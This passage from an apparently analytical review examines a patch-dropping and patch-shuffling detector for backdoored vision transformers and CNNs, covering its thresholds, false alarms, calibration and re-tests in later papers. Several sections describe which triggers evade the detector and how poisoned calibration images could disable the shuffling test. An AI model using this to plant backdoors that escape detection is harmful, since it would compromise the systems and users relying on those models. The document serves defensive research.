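Attack success with the blended picture fell by 39 points, while clean accuracy fell by only 10. Backdoored images were apparently less stable than clean ones, so a detector that flags unusually stable labels would tend to miss them and flag clean images instead. The corner pattern held up better than the blended picture, the opposite of what one would expect if whole-image triggers survived shuffling best.

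Vim may, however, have been trained on the altered images as well as tested on them. Lee and colleagues introduce dropping and shuffling as ways to perturb patches before training. In the corner-pattern experiment, clean accuracy rose by a point when a fifth of the patches were dropped, which would be strange if the network had been given such images only at test time. If Vim was trained on shuffled images, the figures partly reflect how well it learned the trigger in that form.

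### Local triggers move but stay whole

A trigger that fits inside one grid cell stays intact when the cells are shuffled and only changes position. Whether it fits can depend on a few pixels. If exactly centred, the BadCLIP square fills the middle cell of a 7 × 7 grid, but an 8 × 8 grid cuts it into quarters, which the shuffle then scatters. The chance that the shuffle reassembles the quarters correctly anywhere in the image is about three in a million.

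An intact trigger must still work in its new place. On a vision transformer there is a good reason why it might. Ignoring a normalisation step, the first layer decides how much attention the class token pays to a trigger patch $\tau$ at place $j$ by comparing the class token's query $q$ with the patch's key. With $W$ as the matrix that produces keys, that comparison gives

$$q \cdot W(E\tau + p_j) = q \cdot WE\tau + q \cdot Wp_j.$$

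Only the second term depends on the trigger's position, so moving the trigger hardly matters if its pattern produces a large first term.

*PASTA* tested this by training networks with a trigger in one place and then trying it everywhere else. On a vision transformer, a 16-pixel trigger that replaced the central patch during training worked on an average of 99.30% of images across all 196 places. A fainter trigger, added to the underlying pixels instead of replacing them, averaged 79.76%. Its average rose with its strength, from 67.01% at the weakest setting to 98.89% at the strongest, as expected from the formula.

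Position still mattered somewhat. Triggers trained at the centre worked much less well in the four corners. The faint trigger, when trained in the top left corner, worked only along its own row and column. That would make sense if the network had learned similar position codes for places in the same row or column, so that moving the trigger along either changed the second term only a little.

The CNN's trigger, by contrast, worked only at the exact position used in training. Shifting it by a few pixels cut the success rate drastically, and the average over all positions was around 10%. A convolutional filter can respond to a pattern anywhere in the image, and these filters probably did respond to the shifted trigger. But the small CNN in this experiment ended in two dense layers, which can give each position its own weights. *PASTA* also reports only a very limited spread for more advanced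 CNNs, so dense layers may not be the full explanation.

Even on vision transformers, local triggers differ widely in how well they work when moved. *PASTA* found that the BadNets trigger's success rate, averaged over all positions, was between 1% and 15% depending on the dataset, while the tuned BadViT trigger's was close to 100%. Shuffling moves the trigger's patch to a random position, so these averages would predict the success rate after shuffling if scrambling the rest of the image had no effect. It evidently has some effect, since the rates measured after shuffling on a ten-class subset of ImageNet were 55.8% for BadNets and 66.0% for BadViT.

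A local trigger that works anywhere in the image keeps the label fixed under shuffling and produces a low $F_s$, so shuffling may detect it even when dropping does not. A trigger that works only in its original position no longer determines the label in most shuffles. Its $F_s$ then looks like that of a clean image, so detection depends on the dropping test.

### Clean images that need no layout

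Some clean images survive shuffling, as a reflection does, because many small pieces of the image contain evidence for the label. A close-up of a zebra, for example, still shows stripes after its patches are shuffled. In Qin and colleagues' examples, a vision transformer confidently recognised shuffled images of a keeshond (a dog breed) and a magpie that people could no longer make out. They also showed that the surviving features overlap with texture. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained only on rearranged images classified by texture 4.9 to 31.1 percentage points more often than a normally trained network.

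Such images are not rare. The network that scored 84.1% on ordinary photos and 57.8% after one shuffle must have labeled at least 41.9% of all the images correctly both times. It might label many of those images differently after another shuffle, but it may never change its label for an image with a strong texture.

More trials cannot solve this problem. If a shuffle changes the label of a zebra photo and a backdoored photo 2% of the time each, each photo has an 82% chance of keeping its label through ten trials. Over 100 trials, both average two changes. Repetition gives a more precise estimate of each photo's stability, but it can't distinguish two photos that are equally stable.

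The false alarms will therefore fall mostly on particular kinds of pictures. Most German traffic signs are red, white or blue, but the priority-road sign is a yellow diamond, which a network could recognise by colour alone. A detector might flag that sign repeatedly while rarely raising a false alarm on speed limit signs, whose digits are unreadable after shuffling. Smaller patches help if the clean texture is coarser than the trigger's trace, but shuffling preserves the sign's colour at any patch size.

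## The combined detector and how its thresholds decide the result

A defender who has only a photo and its predicted label doesn't know whether to look for a yellow square or a reflection, so Doan and colleagues run both tests on every image. The dropping test flags an image if its label changes too often, and the shuffling test flags it if its label changes too rarely.

### The procedure

Before deployment, the defender collects $K$ clean images (fewer than 1,000 in the original experiments) and applies $T$ random drops and $T$ random shuffles to each. This gives $K$ dropping counts $F_d$ and $K$ shuffling counts $F_s$. The threshold $k_d$ is the 90th percentile of the dropping counts, and $k_s$ is the 10th percentile of the shuffling counts.

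When a new image arrives, the network classifies it once untouched, $T$ times with patches dropped and $T$ times with patches shuffled. The detector flags the image if

$$F_d(x) > k_d \quad \text{or} \quad F_s(x) < k_s.$$

Both comparisons are strict, so an image whose count equals the threshold passes. Here are four invented cases with $T = 10$, $k_d = 1$ and $k_s = 6$:

| Image | $F_d$ | $F_s$ | Result |
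|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with the yellow square | 2 | 9 | flagged by dropping |
| Stop sign under a faint reflection | 0 | 1 | flagged by shuffling |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 0 | 9 | passes |
| Clean priority-road sign | 0 | 3 | wrongly flagged by shuffling |

Each of the two backdoored signs triggers only one of the tests. The detector therefore has to flag an image when either test does, because requiring both would miss both signs.

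### What a decision costs

Testing an image with $T$ trials takes $2T + 1$ classifications, which is 21 for ten trials and 41 for twenty. Calibrating on 1,000 images with ten trials takes another 21,000 classifications, but only once.

Huang and colleagues compared the patch-processing detector with their own method, DetectViT, which needs one pass through the network. On a single graphics card, the patch-processing detector took between 0.67 and 0.83 seconds per image, a little over 50 times as long as DetectViT. That is roughly the ratio expected with $T = 25$.

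The passes can run in parallel, though. BackdoorIDS, the masking method by Huang and colleagues, puts nearly 200 masked copies of each image through the network. Because it processed the copies in parallel, it took only 0.20 seconds on the BadCLIP vision transformer, compared with 0.88 for the patch-processing detector. A defender could batch the drops and shuffles in the same way.

### How many clean images the rule flags

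At most 10% of the calibration images have a dropping count above $k_d$, and at most 10% have a shuffling count below $k_s$. The share that the combined rule flags is

$$P(\text{drop alarm}) + P(\text{shuffle alarm}) - P(\text{both}),$$

so it cannot exceed 20%. If the alarms were independent, the full 10% tails would give $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. If the same images set off both tests, the share would be only 10%, but this is unlikely. A clean image whose label changes after losing six patches will rarely keep that label when all 64 patches move. Few clean images should therefore set off both tests, and the total should be close to the sum of the two tails.

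Doan and colleagues expect the percentile rule to flag only a very small fraction of images when the network has no backdoor. But with the 90th and 10th percentiles as thresholds, it may flag up to one in five, all of them false alarms, because some clean images are always the least stable under dropping and others the most stable under shuffling.

The published false-alarm rates often exceed the 20% ceiling. Doan and colleagues report rates from 0.5% to 79%, depending on the network, dataset and attack, and the two papers by Huang and colleagues report rates from 18% to 32%. Rates far above 20% suggest that the test images behaved differently from the calibration images, or that the thresholds came from some other rule. *PASTA* reports an average of 9.79%, which is closer to what one 10% tail would produce than to what two would.

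A false-alarm rate of 20% matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 image in 100 is backdoored and the detector catches 90% of those. Among 10,000 images it flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of flagged images that are backdoored is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 4\%.$$

A person checking the flagged images would find one backdoored image for every 23 checked. Of the 7,930 images that pass, 10 are backdoored, or about 0.13%. The filter therefore reduces the share of backdoored images about eightfold, but a flag alone is weak evidence of an attack.

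Using the 99th and 1st percentiles would cap the false alarm rate at 2%. If the detection rate stayed at 90%, nearly a third of flagged images would be backdoored. The detection rate would probably fall, though, because stricter thresholds also let more backdoored images through.

The damage from false alarms also depends on which clean images the detector rejects. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which introduces a backdoor planted by rewriting a trained vision transformer's weights, reports results for the dropping test alone on ImageNet. The test flagged 9.04% of clean images, and clean accuracy fell from 78.88% to 76.07%. The paper describes 76.07% as accuracy on the images that passed, but that cannot be right, because even if every rejected image had been classified correctly, accuracy on the rest would still be 76.8%. The figures make sense if a rejected image counts as an error. On that reading,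 the network had labelled only about 31% of the rejected images correctly, so rejecting them lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

False alarms from shuffling are probably more harmful than those from dropping, because they occur on images with unusually stable labels, such as the priority-road sign, and a network is more likely to classify those images correctly.

### The difference between a threshold of 0 and a threshold of 2

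Take a trigger that sits inside one patch, so that dropping 6 of 64 patches removes it in 9.4% of trials. Assume that the label changes whenever the trigger goes and never otherwise. With $h$ as the chance of a change in one trial, the chance that the dropping test flags the image is

$$P(F_d > k_d) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k_d} \binom{T}{j} h^j (1-h)^{T-j}.$$

With ten trials, this gives the following detection rates. The last column is for a trigger that touches four patches and fails if any of them is dropped, which happens in 33% of trials.

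| Threshold $k_d$ | One-patch trigger | Fragile four-patch trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 98% |
| 1 | 24% | 89% |
| 2 | 6% | 70% |
| 3 | 1% | 44% |

The trigger, the network and the backdoored images are the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 makes a detector that catches most one-patch triggers miss nearly all of them. The defender doesn't choose the threshold directly, since it follows from how often clean images change labels.

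The threshold $k_d$ can be quite high. In the *DF-LoGiT* test, with 6 of 64 patches dropped in each of twenty trials, the 90th percentile of label changes per clean image was 6. About 9% of clean images changed their label in at least seven trials, although dropping that many patches lowered average accuracy by less than one point. This minority of very unstable images determined the threshold. With $k_d = 6$, the formula gives the detector about a 0.15% chance of catching a one-patch trigger.

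The same experiment also checks the formula. The backdoor has three possible marks, each small enough to fit in one cell of the dropping grid, and it works when at least two are present. If an image carries exactly two, removing either one disables the backdoor, which happens in 18% of trials. The formula then predicts that the test flags 5.4% of such images, and the measured rate was 6.15%. If an image carries all three, a trial has to remove two of them to disable the backdoor, which happens only 2% of the time. The formula predicts almost no detections in this case, and there were none.

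Dropping patches disabled the two-mark trigger in an average of between three and four of the twenty trials. A threshold of 0 would have flagged 98% of the images with this trigger. The test failed because labels changed even more often on the least stable clean images. The earlier condition for the dropping test, $hb > c$, is therefore too lenient if $c$ is the rate of label changes for the average clean image. The trigger has to break more often than the label changes on a clean image near the 90th percentile for label changes.

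### When counts tie

Label-change counts are whole numbers and many images share the same one, so a threshold at the 90th percentile can give a false-alarm rate below 10%. Suppose that, of 1,000 calibration images, 880 never change their label in ten drops, 70 change it once and 50 change it more often. The 90th percentile is 1, so the test flags only the 50 images above it, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 910 images never change and the other 90 change at least once, the 90th percentile drops to 0 and the false-alarm rate rises to 9%. Having 30 more images that never change therefore raises the detection rate for one-patch triggers from 24% to 63%.

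Ties can disable the shuffling test. If a tenth or more of the clean images never change their label under shuffling, the threshold $k_s$, set at the 10th percentile, is 0. The rule flags an image only if $F_s < k_s$, and a count can't be less than 0, so the test never flags anything. It passes even a photo with a reflection that keeps its label through every shuffle, which is the clearest case it was designed to catch.

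This could easily happen with large pieces, which leave many clean photos recognisable. If the shuffling test never fires, the combined detector's false alarms come from at most one 10% tail. That would fit the average in *PASTA*, although we cannot tell from a false-alarm rate alone which test fired.

The dropping test has a similar failure at the other end. If a tenth of the clean images change their label in every trial, $k_d$ equals $T$ and no count can exceed it. This might happen with a fragile CNN and heavy dropping.

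Replacing $F_s < k_s$ with $F_s \le k_s$ would let the shuffling test flag images again, but it would flag every image whose count equals $k_s$. If 15% of clean images never change their label, the false-alarm rate from shuffling alone would be 15%. Flagging a random two-thirds of the tied images would bring the rate back to 10%, but would miss a third of the backdoored images with a count of 0. Using smaller patches is a better solution if it makes the labels of more clean images change.

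### Trials, dropped patches and patch size

In the published 2023 version of their paper, Doan and colleagues describe $F_d$ and $F_s$ as estimates of the probability that the label changes. Strictly, the estimates are $F_d/T$ and $F_s/T$. They are rough when there are few trials: for the one-patch trigger, whose true rate is 9.4%, the standard error is 9 percentage points with ten trials and 3 with a hundred.

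Running more trials can raise or lower the detection rate, depending on the threshold. With a threshold of 5% of the trials, going from 20 to 100 trials raises the detection rate for the one-patch trigger from 57% to 92%, but with a threshold of 20%, going from 10 to 100 trials lowers it from 6% to below 0.1%. The rate falls at the higher threshold because backdoored images that exceed it do so by chance, which happens less often with more trials.

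The defender has to recompute $k_d$ whenever the number of dropped patches changes. Heavier dropping changes more clean labels, but the threshold rises with them and keeps the dropping test's share of false alarms at or below 10%. Heavier dropping therefore improves detection only if the number of label changes on triggered images rises faster than the threshold. For the two-mark trigger in *DF-LoGiT*, dropping 30% of the patches instead of 10% cut attack success from 81% to 49%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.9%. At 30%, the trigger would fail in about ten of twenty trials. The test would catch most of these images if the 90th percentile of label changes on clean images stayed well below ten, but that can't be determined from average accuracy.

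The two tests can use different grids, since each has its own count and threshold. For a 224-pixel image and a network with 16-pixel patches, the settings that worked well for Doan and colleagues would give an 8 × 8 grid for dropping and a 14 × 14 grid for shuffling. A defender who expects only local triggers could also run the dropping test alone, as in the *DF-LoGiT* experiment. Doing so halves both the number of trials and the upper limit on false alarms.

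### Where the calibration images come from

A percentile computed from a sample is itself an estimate. Ignoring ties, the share of new clean images above $k_d$ has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / K},$$

which is 1 percentage point for 1,000 calibration images and 3 points for 100. With 100 images, a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% could easily be 5% or 15% in practice. Ties can make this worse, because a few images may move the threshold by a whole step.

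The 20% ceiling is guaranteed only if the calibration images resemble those the network will receive in use. Suppose 5% of the calibration images are priority-road signs, whose colour keeps their labels stable under shuffling, and that all of them fall below $k_s$. They then make up half of the shuffling test's 10% of false alarms. On a road where 15% of the signs are of this type, the same threshold would flag 19.5% of clean images, before counting any alarms from dropping. Photos taken at night could also raise the dropping count if they are harder for the network to classify.

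Huang and colleagues argue that detectors that use a small auxiliary dataset depend heavily on how well it matches the network's training data. Their experiments with DetectViT give some indirect evidence for this. Like the combined detector, DetectViT flags an image if either of two scores crosses its threshold, but its scores measure attention, and each threshold is three standard deviations above the calibration average. In theory, each score should flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images.

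Huang and colleagues measured much higher rates, which depended on the calibration set. On the network with the TrojViT backdoor, going from 64 to 128 nature photos cut false alarms from 13.82% to 5.94%. With 128 images from other sources, the rate ranged from 3.66% for flowers to 13.73% for a collection of everyday scenes. More images did not always help. On the BadCLIP network, doubling the number of food photos raised false alarms from 7.52% to 8.52%. A threshold at three standard deviations depends on the far tail of the scores, about which a small sample gives little information. A 90th percentile may be steadier, but a biased sample would still skew it, however large the sample.

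The calibration set may also contain backdoored images. Suppose 3% of its images carry a reflection and have the lowest shuffling counts. They take up 3 of the 10 percentage points below $k_s$, so the threshold falls to about the 7th percentile of the clean images. The test then flags slightly fewer images but still works. If 10% carry the reflection, $k_s$ falls to the level of the backdoored images, and the test loses most of its power. The dropping test has the same problem when unstable backdoored images fill the top tenth of its counts.

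An attacker might need to supply fewer than 10% of the calibration images, because some clean images may also keep their label under every shuffle. If 8% of clean images do, then in a set of 970 clean images and 30 backdoored ones that never change label, 10.8% of the images score 0. The threshold is then 0, and the shuffling test never flags an image. The defender therefore needs calibration images from a source the attacker cannot reach, and cannot sample them from the suspect training data.

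### Setting thresholds without clean images

Doan and colleagues also consider a defender who has received a possibly poisoned training set and has no images known to be clean. The defender trains a network on the whole set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), long enough for the network to learn the backdoor. The defender then runs the detector on the training images, deletes those it flags and trains again on the rest. Without known clean images to calibrate the thresholds, the defender fixes them at $k_d = 0$ and $k_s = T$.

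Taken literally, these are the most aggressive thresholds the rule allows. A single label change under dropping exceeds $k_d$, and a single unchanged label under shuffling puts $F_s$ below $k_s$. An image passes only if dropping never changes its label and shuffling always does. For a clean image with a chance $c$ of changing under a drop and $c_s$ of changing under a shuffle, the probability of passing is

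$$(1-c)^T \, c_s^T.$$

With ten trials and $c = 2\%$, this probability is 82% if shuffling always changes the label, 28% if it does so nine times in ten, and less than 0.1% if it does so half the time. Even an image that shuffling makes unrecognisable may fail. If the network's output is then random among CIFAR10's ten classes, it will match the original label in one trial out of ten on average, and only 35% of such images will get a different label in all ten shuffles.

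In this setting, the number of trials $T$ acts as the threshold. More trials give every image more chances to fail, and with enough trials the detector would delete almost the entire training set. With calibrated thresholds, however, the number of false alarms stays roughly constant as $T$ grows.

An aggressive filter makes more sense for cleaning training data than for screening images at inference. Deleting a clean training image loses only one example, while leaving a few hundred poisoned ones may be enough to plant the backdoor again. Subramanya and colleagues planted theirs with 600. At inference, the same thresholds would reject most ordinary images on many networks. Doan and colleagues' claim that the defence remains very effective without clean images therefore applies to filtering and retraining, but not to a defender who has only a finished network.

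It is also doubtful that the retraining experiment used both tests in this literal form. The clean accuracy of the retrained vision transformers stayed within about 1.2% of its earlier value. This would be surprising if the filter had deleted most of the clean training images, though not impossible, because networks pre-trained on a large photo collection can cope with losing many examples. A simpler explanation is that the experiment ran only the dropping test, since its attack used a local trigger. With $k_d = 0$, ten trials and $c = 2\%$, dropping alone would delete 18% of the clean images.

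## The original experiments on vision transformers and convolutional networks

Doan and colleagues tested their detector in two situations, one where a defender screens images sent to a network that already has a backdoor, and one where the defender filters a poisoned training set and trains again. They posted the preprint in June 2022, revised it in January 2023, and published the paper at the AAAI conference that June.

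### Networks and attacks

Doan and colleagues tested two vision transformers (the original ViT and DeiT) and three CNNs (Vgg11, ResNet18 and BiT) on CIFAR10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet. They started with weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large photo collection, and fine-tuned all five networks on the poisoned data. They poisoned fewer than 10% of the training images and relabeled those images with the target label. The main attacks were the BadNets square in the bottom right corner and the ReFool reflection. They also tried WaNet's warp and SinglePixel's one-pixel change.

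The attacks worked on every network. On ViT, the square trigger succeeded on 96.46% of GTSRB images, 98.02% of TinyImageNet images and 98.47% of CIFAR10 images. The warping trigger succeeded on at least 99.7% of images on every dataset. DeiT's success rates for the square trigger were slightly below 96% on two datasets, although the paper's text reports rates above 96% for both transformers. The CNNs' rates for the square trigger ranged from 88.57% to 97.09%.

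Doan and colleagues conclude from this that vision transformers are at least as vulnerable as CNNs. Later experiments on ImageNet support this for local triggers. Yuan and colleagues found that a 16-pixel white square in the corner succeeded on 96.3% of images with DeiT-S and 94.1% with ResNet-50. For whole-image triggers, which architecture is more vulnerable depends on the attack. When Yuan and colleagues blended in a picture at 2% strength during training, the backdoor worked on about 21% of images with the DeiT models and about 95% with the ResNets. Most of this difference disappeared at 4% strength. Subramanya and colleagues found the opposite ranking with WaNet, which had a success rate of 41.8% on ViT-Base and between 12.8% and 32.2% on three CNNs.

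Users might notice the WaNet backdoor in the TinyImageNet ViT from clean accuracy alone. The model classified 77.48% of clean images correctly, nine percentage points lower than the ViT with the BadNets backdoor.

### Detection rates and false alarms

For ViT on CIFAR10, the detector flagged 90.08% of images backdoored with the BadNets square and passed 99.48% of clean images. On TinyImageNet, it flagged 95.80% of backdoored images but passed only 64.75% of clean ones. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

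| BadNets square | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90.1% / 0.5% | 94.9% / 1.2% | 95.8% / 35.3% |
| DeiT | 91.9% / 3.8% | 93.6% / 2.3% | 95.8% / 35.3% |
| Vgg11 | 88.1% / 37.1% | 20.2% / 19.3% | 81.3% / 79.5% |
| ResNet18 | 88.8% / 10.7% | 93.8% / 10.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% |
| BiT | 90.0% / 12.3% | 93.9% / 7.1% | 98.6% / 57.4% |

The text summarises these results too favourably. It reports detection rates above 88% for CNNs, but Vgg11 reached only 20% on GTSRB and 81% on TinyImageNet. It also reports false alarm rates below 3% for vision transformers, but this holds for only three of the six cases, and the rate on TinyImageNet was about twelve times that figure.

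Results for the reflection varied more between networks:

| ReFool reflection | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90.0% / 16.8% | 84.1% / 4.4% | 90.9% / 12.3% |
| DeiT | 66.8% / 18.5% | 83.6% / 6.4% | 85.3% / 15.0% |
| Vgg11 | 18.0% / 17.2% | 80.0% / 1.5% | 69.9% / 2.9% |
| ResNet18 | 48.9% / 10.7% | 80.2% / 3.4% | 12.0% / 4.0% |
| BiT | 79.1% / 33.1% | 83.3% / 7.9% | 5.1% / 1.1% |

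ViT had the highest detection rate on all three datasets. BiT's detection rate for reflections on TinyImageNet was only 5.1%, although BiT is a large network that classified most clean images in that dataset correctly.

Doan and colleagues give no detection rates for WaNet or SinglePixel. The evidence that shuffling detects whole-image triggers therefore comes only from reflections and may not apply to warps such as WaNet's.

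### Why the false alarms do not fit the stated rule

The percentile rule that Doan and colleagues describe should flag at most about 20% of clean images on any network if the test images resemble the calibration images. Sampling error is far too small to explain a rate of 35%, let alone 79%.

The differences between networks are just as hard to explain. Calibration gives an unstable network a higher dropping threshold, which should cancel out its instability. ViT and Vgg11 would then have similar false-alarm rates, apart from ties, and ViT's advantage would appear in its detection rate. For the square, however, the networks differed more in false alarms than in detection. On CIFAR10, the five detection rates lie within four points of each other, while false-alarm rates range from 0.5% to 37.1%.

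A single low threshold for every network would produce this pattern. If the dropping test used $k_d = 0$, it would flag every clean image whose label changed even once. That would be rare for ViT on CIFAR10, where dropping patches barely affected accuracy, and much more common on TinyImageNet or with Vgg11. The retraining experiment used $k_d = 0$, so the detection experiments may have used it too. Alternatively, the calibration images may have been easier than the test images. Training images would be easier because the network has already fitted them, but the paper describes the calibration images as held out. The paper does not give the values of $k_d$ and $k_s$ used for detection, which would settle the question.

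### Whether both tests ran on every image

The results probably don't show how well the two tests work together.

For ViT with the BadNets backdoor, only 0.52% of clean CIFAR10 images caused an alarm. Tied counts could give the dropping test such a low rate under the percentile rule, but if both tests ran, the shuffling test must also have flagged almost nothing. Ties might have stopped it from flagging images too, but it's simpler to assume that only the dropping test ran.

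BiT's results on TinyImageNet also suggest that patch dropping did not cause the false alarms. The detector flagged 57.4% of clean images on the network with the BadNets backdoor and 1.1% on the one with the ReFool backdoor. Both networks have the same design and received clean TinyImageNet images, so if dropping caused the alarms on the first, it should have caused many on the second. Vgg11 shows a similar contrast, with 79.5% for BadNets and 2.9% for ReFool. The different backdoors may affect stability somewhat, but hardly enough to explain gaps this large.

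Doan and colleagues most likely used dropping against the square and shuffling against the reflection. Their plots pair the tests and attacks the same way. But the ReFool figures are less clear, because seven of the 15 false-alarm rates exceed the 10% that calibrated shuffling alone would allow. They may have run both tests in some of these cases, or the shuffling thresholds may also have come from a different rule.

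If each set of results does come from one test, they give a rough idea of the combined false-alarm rate. It can't be lower than the higher of the two rates or higher than their sum. Assuming that clean images behave alike on both backdoored networks, the combined rate for ViT would be:

- between 16.8% and 17.3% on CIFAR10
- between 4.4% and 5.6% on GTSRB
- between 35% and 48% on TinyImageNet

On CIFAR10, a defender guarding against both attacks would lose about one clean image in six, compared with one in 200 for the dropping test alone.

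### Varying the number and size of patches

To choose the settings, Doan and colleagues plotted how the two rates changed with the number of patches dropped and the size of the shuffled patches. For dropping, they used the BadNets square, an 8 × 8 grid and four networks (all except BiT). The horizontal axis is marked from 10 to 60 patches. They recommend dropping 10% of the patches, or about six, which is at the low end of that range, so the plot gives little evidence about whether dropping two or three would work better.

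They report that dropping 10% of patches consistently gave both a higher detection rate and a higher true negative rate. The higher true negative rate would be surprising if they had recalibrated the threshold for each amount of dropping, because the percentile rule would then keep the share of flagged clean images at or below 10% every time. With a fixed threshold, heavier dropping would cause more false alarms.

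The shuffling experiments used the reflection, all five networks and patch sizes from about 5 to 30, presumably in pixels. Detection was generally better on the vision transformers, and it was consistently effective when the patches were close to the size the transformers were trained with. A related accuracy plot includes patch sizes up to 60, even for CIFAR10. CIFAR10 photos are only 32 pixels wide, so if the sizes are in pixels, the researchers must have enlarged the photos before cutting them up.

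Some labels in the paper are wrong or contradictory. The caption of the dropping plot defines the true negative rate as the share of clean images wrongly flagged, while the text defines it as the share not flagged. The text must be right, because the detection results mark the highest values as the best. The caption of the shuffling accuracy plot wrongly describes it as a plot of dropped patches. The description of the procedure includes a "PatchTranslate" step, which the paper never defines, where the context indicates shuffling.

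### Filtering the training data and retraining

In the retraining experiment, Doan and colleagues stopped the initial training at 50 epochs to save computation, when the network was within a few percentage points of its best accuracy. They then filtered the training set and trained again on the remaining images. They used a local trigger and reported no retraining results for reflections or warps.

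The table shows the attack success rate after retraining, followed by the relative change in clean accuracy.

| Network | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 10.01% / +0.01% | 0.48% / −0.31% | 0.51% / −1.03% |
| DeiT | 9.96% / −0.08% | 0.47% / −0.58% | 0.50% / +1.15% |
| ResNet18 | 15.77% / −4.53% | 0.46% / −2.31% | 0.55% / −5.65% |
| BiT | 10.39% / −1.43% | 0.48% / −1.85% | 0.52% / −10.6% |

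An attack success rate of 10% on CIFAR10 means the backdoor is gone, because a tenth of the stamped test images already belong to the target class. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the corresponding rate is 0.5%. Only ResNet18 on CIFAR10 stayed clearly above the rate for its dataset. The 5.8 points above 10% could come from a weakened backdoor or from ordinary errors in favour of the target class.

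These target-class images may also explain why the dropping test caught only about 90% of backdoored images on CIFAR10. If the target label is "airplane", a photo of an airplane keeps that label whether or not the trigger works. Dropping the trigger doesn't change the label, so it doesn't cause the test to flag the photo. If the detection experiment included such images, the detection rate could hardly exceed 90%, and most of the images that ViT's detector missed would have been harmless. DeiT's rate of 91.9% is slightly above this limit, so some target-class images must have changed label for other reasons.

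Doan and colleagues attribute the CNNs' loss of clean accuracy to false alarms, which make the filter delete clean training images as well as poisoned ones. This is plausible for BiT on TinyImageNet, where the detector had flagged more than half of the clean test images. But they don't report how many training images the filter deleted. Retraining with the same number of clean images removed at random would show whether accuracy fell because of how many images were deleted or which kinds.

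The paper's text understates the CNNs' losses here too. It reports a drop of almost 1.5% for BiT and suggests that large-scale pre-training limits the damage, but that drop is the CIFAR10 result. On TinyImageNet, BiT's accuracy fell from 80.99% to 72.34%, a relative loss almost twice that of ResNet18. The paper's figure of about 89% for the relative fall in ResNet18's attack success rate on CIFAR10 is impossible, because the rate ended at 15.77% and would have had to start above 140%.

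### The missing number of trials

Neither the January 2023 preprint nor the conference version gives $T$, the number of random trials per image. The paper gives only upper limits for the share of poisoned images and the size of the calibration set. The conference version states only that Vgg11's retraining results were worse than those of the other CNNs, and for the details it refers readers to supplementary material that is not attached to the article.

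We can't work out $T$ from the detection rates either. Suppose the dropping test used $k_d = 0$ and removed 6 of 64 patches. If the square fills one patch, catching 95.8% of backdoored images takes about 32 trials. If it touches four patches and stops working when any of them is removed, 8 trials are enough. Both values are possible unless we know the square's size and how much damage it tolerates.

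Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose a value. A detector's results can change greatly with the number of trials and the threshold, so a different result doesn't necessarily contradict the original.

### Is the effect unique to vision transformers?

Doan and colleagues conclude that the effect of patch processing on backdoors is unique to vision transformers. One way to check this is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives 0 for a detector that flags images at random and 100 points for a perfect one. ViT has the largest difference for both attacks on all three datasets, and DeiT has the second largest in five of the six cases. The two vision transformers therefore did have an advantage in this experiment.

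The detector also worked on CNNs. On GTSRB, the difference against the square trigger was 87 points for BiT and 94 for ViT. Against the reflection trigger, it was between 75 and 80 points for all five networks, and higher for Vgg11 than for DeiT. Some of these gaps between networks are too small to mean much. Every rate in the ReFool results is a multiple of 0.1%, which is consistent with 1,000 clean and 1,000 backdoored test images. With that many images, the standard error of an 84% detection rate is about 1.2 points, before counting variation between training runs.

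The CNNs didn't all fail on the same datasets and attacks, which is some evidence that convolution itself isn't the cause. Vgg11's detector was no better than chance against the square on GTSRB and against the reflection on CIFAR10. On TinyImageNet it caught 69.9% of reflections, while the detectors for ResNet18 and BiT missed nearly all of them. Each network has only one pair of rates per dataset and attack. BiT's 5.1% detection rate came with very few false alarms, and a looser threshold might have caught many more reflections. Comparing all five networks at the same false-alarm rate would be fairer.

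Part of the transformers' advantage may also come from being better classifiers. Vgg11 classified only 62% of clean TinyImageNet images correctly, compared with 86% for ViT, and a network's label changes easily when its confidence is low. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole advantage, since BiT reached 81% and still had far more false alarms than ViT against the square. Training matters too. Jain and colleagues made a CNN much more stable by training it on partly blacked-out images.

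Other experiments suggest that vision transformers respond to triggers differently from CNNs. Subramanya and colleagues used interpretation maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. The maps highlighted a local trigger on transformers but not on CNNs, even when the trigger had never been visible in the training images. The researchers also replaced the attention layers of a small ViT with layers that mix patches using fixed weights. Average attack success over three attacks fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.2% to 72.7%. Attention seems to make a network more responsive to triggers. They did not run the dropping or shuffling tests on these networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention also makes backdoored images easier to detect.

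## Re-tests in 2026 and why they disagree

Later researchers did not have the original thresholds or number of trials, so they had to choose their own. Three papers from 2026 used the patch-processing detector as a baseline for new methods, and their results conflict. Against the BadViT attack, whose tuned trigger fills one patch, the detector caught 90.6% of backdoored images in one paper and between 0% and 35.4% in another.

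Huang and colleagues wrote two of the three papers, each to introduce a new detector, and a weak baseline makes a new detector look better. The third, *PASTA*, introduces an attack, which looks more dangerous when existing defences fail. So nobody had much reason to look for the old detector's best settings. The papers don't give the grid, the number of dropped patches or the number of trials $T$ used for it. The code that Huang and colleagues have released for both of their methods may contain these settings, and *PASTA* promises code on publication.

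### High detection rates and many false alarms

In *BackdoorIDS* (March 2026), Huang and colleagues tested the detector in four classification set-ups. One of the attacks, DRUPE, uses BadEncoder's white corner square but also trains the network to give backdoored and clean images similar embeddings, which makes them harder to tell apart. The last two columns show the attack success rate and the clean accuracy before and after filtering. A flagged backdoored image counts as a failed attack, and a flagged clean image counts as a wrong classification.

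| Attack, network and test images | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18, house numbers (SVHN) | 84.3% | 22.7% | 99.5% → 15.1% | 79.1% → 59.3% |
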